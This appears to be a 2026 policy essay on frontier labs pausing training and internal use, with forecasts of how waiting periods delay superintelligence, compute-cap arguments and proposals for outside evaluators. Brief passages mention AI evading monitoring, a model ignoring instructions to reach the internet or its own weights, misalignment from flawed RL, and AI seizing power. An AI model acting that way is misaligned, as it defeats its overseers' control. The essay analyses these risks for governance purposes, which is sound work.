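| OpenAI, August | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models; largest run on hold | Some research use stopped, then resumed under tighter controls | Astra slowed; existing products continued |
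| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks' pause on some unreleased models | Tighter access and less internet traffic | No delay announced |
| OpenAI, September | Latest models halted, with no date for resuming | No general halt announced | GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled |
| Anthropic, November | Next model's pretraining delayed by at least six weeks | One model limited; 14-day wait before using new models to improve future ones | New frontier models held until filters improve |

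Straight after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored this work in stages, and a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still paused in mid-August. The company moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first, so the slowdown affected other work more.

But OpenAI kept using AI agents at a large scale. On the day in early September that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the industry to slow down, the company reported 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every workday by its human staff, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says that other research also continued during the August pause. Davis (2026), summarising the Wall Street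 Journal's report, says that OpenAI would keep using the model underlying the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for research.

Anthropic's limit on internal use of one frontier model went further than keeping a model from the public, but Amodei didn't say how long it lasted or how much work it affected. The 14-day rule is experimental and fairly narrow, since the company can still use a new model for other work during that time. For the largest advances, Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one his company is trying.

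Public release therefore seems to have slowed more consistently than internal use, as expected from the incentives described in the last section. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, warns that delaying only the public release widens the gap between the AI a company has and what the public understands about it. It argues that if AI ever becomes able to seize power, the dangerous period will begin inside the company, so stopping the public release would probably come too late.

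Delaying training avoids that problem, since neither the company nor the public has the new model. This makes Anthropic's pretraining delay more significant than another hold on release would have been. But Anthropic could still use its existing models for research during those weeks. Even under the new rule, if Anthropic used its next model internally for six weeks before release, as it did with Mythos Preview, it could use that model to help build the successor for four of those weeks.

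## How long could an AI leader wait, and what would the time buy?

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining may postpone dangerous AI by two to three days, according to the median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland, who works for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

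He expects more from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, if the company keeps this up as AI research accelerates. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would have a larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. The table shows Lifland's results, with the paper's in the last column.

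| Wait before research use | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The model simulates a loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model, which he calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

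### Why the effects differ so much

If a lab waits before using a new model in its own research, it slows the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a lab's present models make its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and a new one would make it 2.5 times as fast. If the lab waits two months before using the new model, it does four months' worth of unaided research in that time instead of five. Once it starts using the new model, it can make up the missing month of work in about 12 days.

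So in this example a 60-day wait sets the lab back only 12 days, because the researchers still have a model that is nearly as good. But the lab loses time again with every new model, and it loses more if each model is a larger improvement on the last.

During a pretraining delay, researchers can still use their best models to find better training methods, and can run experiments on chips that the pretraining run would have occupied. A run that starts six weeks late may therefore use better methods. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to faster progress later if the limit ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. A six-week delay probably meets both conditions.

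Delaying a public release slows the loop even less, because the company can use the finished model for research in the meantime. The delay is mainly useful for fixing faults that would harm the public, such as weak filters.

The figure of two or three days also excludes what the company does with the six weeks. If 100 employees spend all that time on safety, they do more than 11 person-years of work. That work could matter much more than the delay itself, although Anthropic could have moved the same people to safety without delaying pretraining.

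### How reliable are the estimates?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to automate AI research will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

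The dates can shift a lot depending on how quickly AI learns which research results will be valuable in practice, not just score well on tests. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a variant of the model in which AI learns this more slowly. In that variant, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. This 20-month delay is several times longer than any in the table.

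The ranking of the delays is more reliable than their exact lengths, but the ranking still depends on how much AI contributes to research. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If the true share is much lower, waiting to use AI for research would gain less time.

### What a leader can afford alone

On these estimates, a leader can easily delay pretraining by six weeks or wait 14 days without anyone's help. A 60- to 90-day wait is harder, because a company that adopted it alone would reach full automation of AI research about two months later, which could use up most of its lead over other American developers.

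The lead over China allows somewhat more time. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts that lead at six to nine months. By that estimate, American companies could all wait two months together and stay ahead, but not a year.

### The argument from computing power

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Wang estimates that it has about seven times as much. Parrack thinks the lead in months is the wrong thing to measure.

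More computing power lets a lab run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so a lab with twice the computing power isn't twice as fast. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. That is close to a square-root rule, under which a lab needs four times the computing power to double its speed.

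The American lab could then match its rival's speed with about 29% of its computing power. If it used 57% for research, twice as much as the Chinese lab uses, it could still extend its lead and use the rest for safety and security. If it stopped capabilities research for three months and then returned to full speed, it could recover the lost ground in a little over three months.

Parrack adds that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half its computing power into research and one American project matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else as China would. If three American labs each matched China, the figure would be 15, so this part of the argument doesn't depend much on how many labs compete.

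He also doubts that slowing down would delay progress much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of them. Slowing down would also give labs time to protect their models from theft.

#### Where the argument could fail

American labs have had far more computing power for years, yet Chinese labs have stayed within months of them. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If research speed followed the square-root rule, Anthropic should have been pulling away from them quickly. Distillation may explain why it didn't. Parrack can also reply that computing power is becoming more useful as AI takes over more of the research, but there is little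 past evidence of how much more useful.

Parrack considers three other objections. One is that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, which would shrink the leading American lab's advantage. A lab with a quarter of America's total, for example, would have only 2.25 times as much computing power as a single Chinese national project, which by the square-root rule would make it 1.5 times as fast.

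The second objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. This applies more to a long slowdown than to a short one, because China would have more time to buy or build chips. The third is that the United States might fall behind by accident, and American labs might discover this only afterward.

The argument also applies more to a country than to a company. Anthropic can't rely on having nine times OpenAI's computing power, so it has little protection against an American rival that doesn't slow down.

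### How much time is enough?

In his September essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them, but they can learn a lot from today's models.

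Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. He doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

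These views are partly compatible, because two years could reduce a risk greatly and still leave it unacceptable. But Amodei has also said that the right choices could make the risks very small, and there he and Lifland disagree about how quickly safety research progresses. In the second section's worked example, the leader's system had an 80% chance of working safely, and that chance rose by two percentage points a month. At that rate it would reach 99% in less than ten months. At 0.2 points a month, it would take almost eight years.

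No one has measured the real rate, which determines whether the United States needs China's cooperation. If a year is enough, American companies could perhaps get that time by slowing down together and making their lead more secure. If it takes eight years, their lead would run out long before they finished, even if Parrack is right about computing power.

Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to persuade China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants international coordination alongside export controls. Lifland's plan is riskier at the start because the pause would use up part of the lead before anyone knew how China would respond.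 Resuming development would limit the loss, but only if American officials could tell fairly soon that the talks had failed.

Gould and Bostock point out that even the waiting periods Amodei proposes would not provide the year or two he wants. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting about 174 days with each new model. The wait would probably have to be longer, because in their results each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence less than each day of a 14-day wait.

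### Making it safer to wait

#### Outside evaluators

A leader can wait longer if it can confirm that its rivals are waiting too. Amodei wants every leading AI company to admit outside evaluators like those already working inside Anthropic, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would check whether each company kept its commitments and report incidents. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the industry.

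Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A rival that saw such a jump would have good reason to suspect that Anthropic had started using a much better model.

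The evaluators inside Anthropic can reassure OpenAI, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI from them, so a leader that lets evaluators in first gets little protection until others do the same. Checking compliance in China would be harder still. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes advice from RAND that the United States should now build the technology to verify possible agreements, before it knows whether it will want one.

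#### Waiting periods and compute caps

A waiting period that binds every company would be fairly easy for a leader to accept, because all the companies would lose a similar amount of time and their ranking would change little. Evaluators could check compliance by looking at which models a company's researchers use. The hardest part is deciding when a model is different enough to count as new. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially.

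Lifland welcomes waiting periods but also wants caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He prefers caps to rules that block a model until its developer has proved it safe, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes over such proofs. An inspector can check compliance with a cap by counting chips, without judging whether a model is safe.

A cap's effect on progress is uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In the model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does task length. But the model rules out the possibility that AI could keep accelerating through better software alone, which many people who want a cap fear.

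Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He doubts that caps on computing power alone would do much to slow such innovation. He also finds that the computing power needed for the more demanding improvements doubles each year. If that continues, a fixed cap would become more restrictive over time.

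If a cap set the same limit for every company, the one with the most chips would lose its main advantage. A cap set as a share of each company's chips would preserve that advantage, so the leader would be more likely to agree to it and its rivals would be less likely to.

#### Limits on capability

On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

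OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of eight is about as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose between eight equally likely ones. Pachocki, who proposed the measure, also published OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes him as saying that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but that the need for shared standards was more urgent.

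Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A common ceiling would also be worse for a leader than a common waiting period, because the leader would reach the ceiling first and then have to stop advancing while the others caught up. The leader makes the same sacrifice in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

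Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of relying on pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. The most serious is that it leaves out everything a model learns afterwards, during reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives his example of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on an index of general capability, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

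A company could also change its training in ways that made its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions another problem Anthropic raised, that labs could use the time to find better ways to train.

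In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress such a limit would allow. Open-weight models with the same perplexity have been improving about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading closed models, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so a year's progress would take about 23 months. That delay is much longer than any waiting period in the table would cause. But Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

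Kaplan would add measures of a model's abilities after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Companies would find it harder to cheat on several measures, but they would have more to argue about when the measures disagreed.

### Who could make rivals wait?

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination on pacing are legally difficult and need government support. Pachocki's proposal may avoid part of this problem because each company would adopt the limits individually, but that also makes it easier for a company to drop its limits when a rival breaks its own.

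In September, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Donald Trump refused to help. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident.

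Trump's position leaves room for some cooperation. When Xi Jinping, China's president, visited Washington later that month, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, wrote that the two presidents were expected to discuss AI again in Shenzhen in November. A hotline could make each country less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack, though it doesn't slow anyone down.

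The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already require companies to slow down, with very little preparation. If so, the obstacle is political. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, though he expects people to dispute those judgements. Mowshowitz adds that legal liability isn't enough by itself, because companies' incentives don't match the public's.

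### What a developer should ask

A developer should decide separately whether to release a model, whether to let its staff use it for ordinary work, and whether to use it to build the next model.

Before a public release, it should ask:

- Which faults would harm people outside the company, and how quickly is work on them reducing that harm?
- Could a few trusted partners find most of the remaining faults first?
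- How much could rivals gain by distilling the model, and could the company undo the damage by withdrawing it?

Before ordinary internal use, the questions are mostly about control and security:

- What could the model reach if it ignored its instructions, including the internet and its own weights?
- Would someone notice in time to stop it, even at night or when thousands of agents were running?
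- Does anyone outside the company know that the model exists and what it can do?

Research use affects the lead most. Before it begins, the developer should ask:

- How much faster would research go than with the model that staff already use?
- If the new model had a hidden fault, how would the company find it before the model helped to train a successor?
- Are rivals waiting as well, and what evidence does the company have besides their word?
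- Which test result would end the wait, and who outside the company would confirm it?

The developer should usually wait if the new model would speed up research only slightly, because it would lose little by doing so. With a large speedup, the developer would give up much more of its lead by waiting, but would also have less time to catch a fault before it spread.
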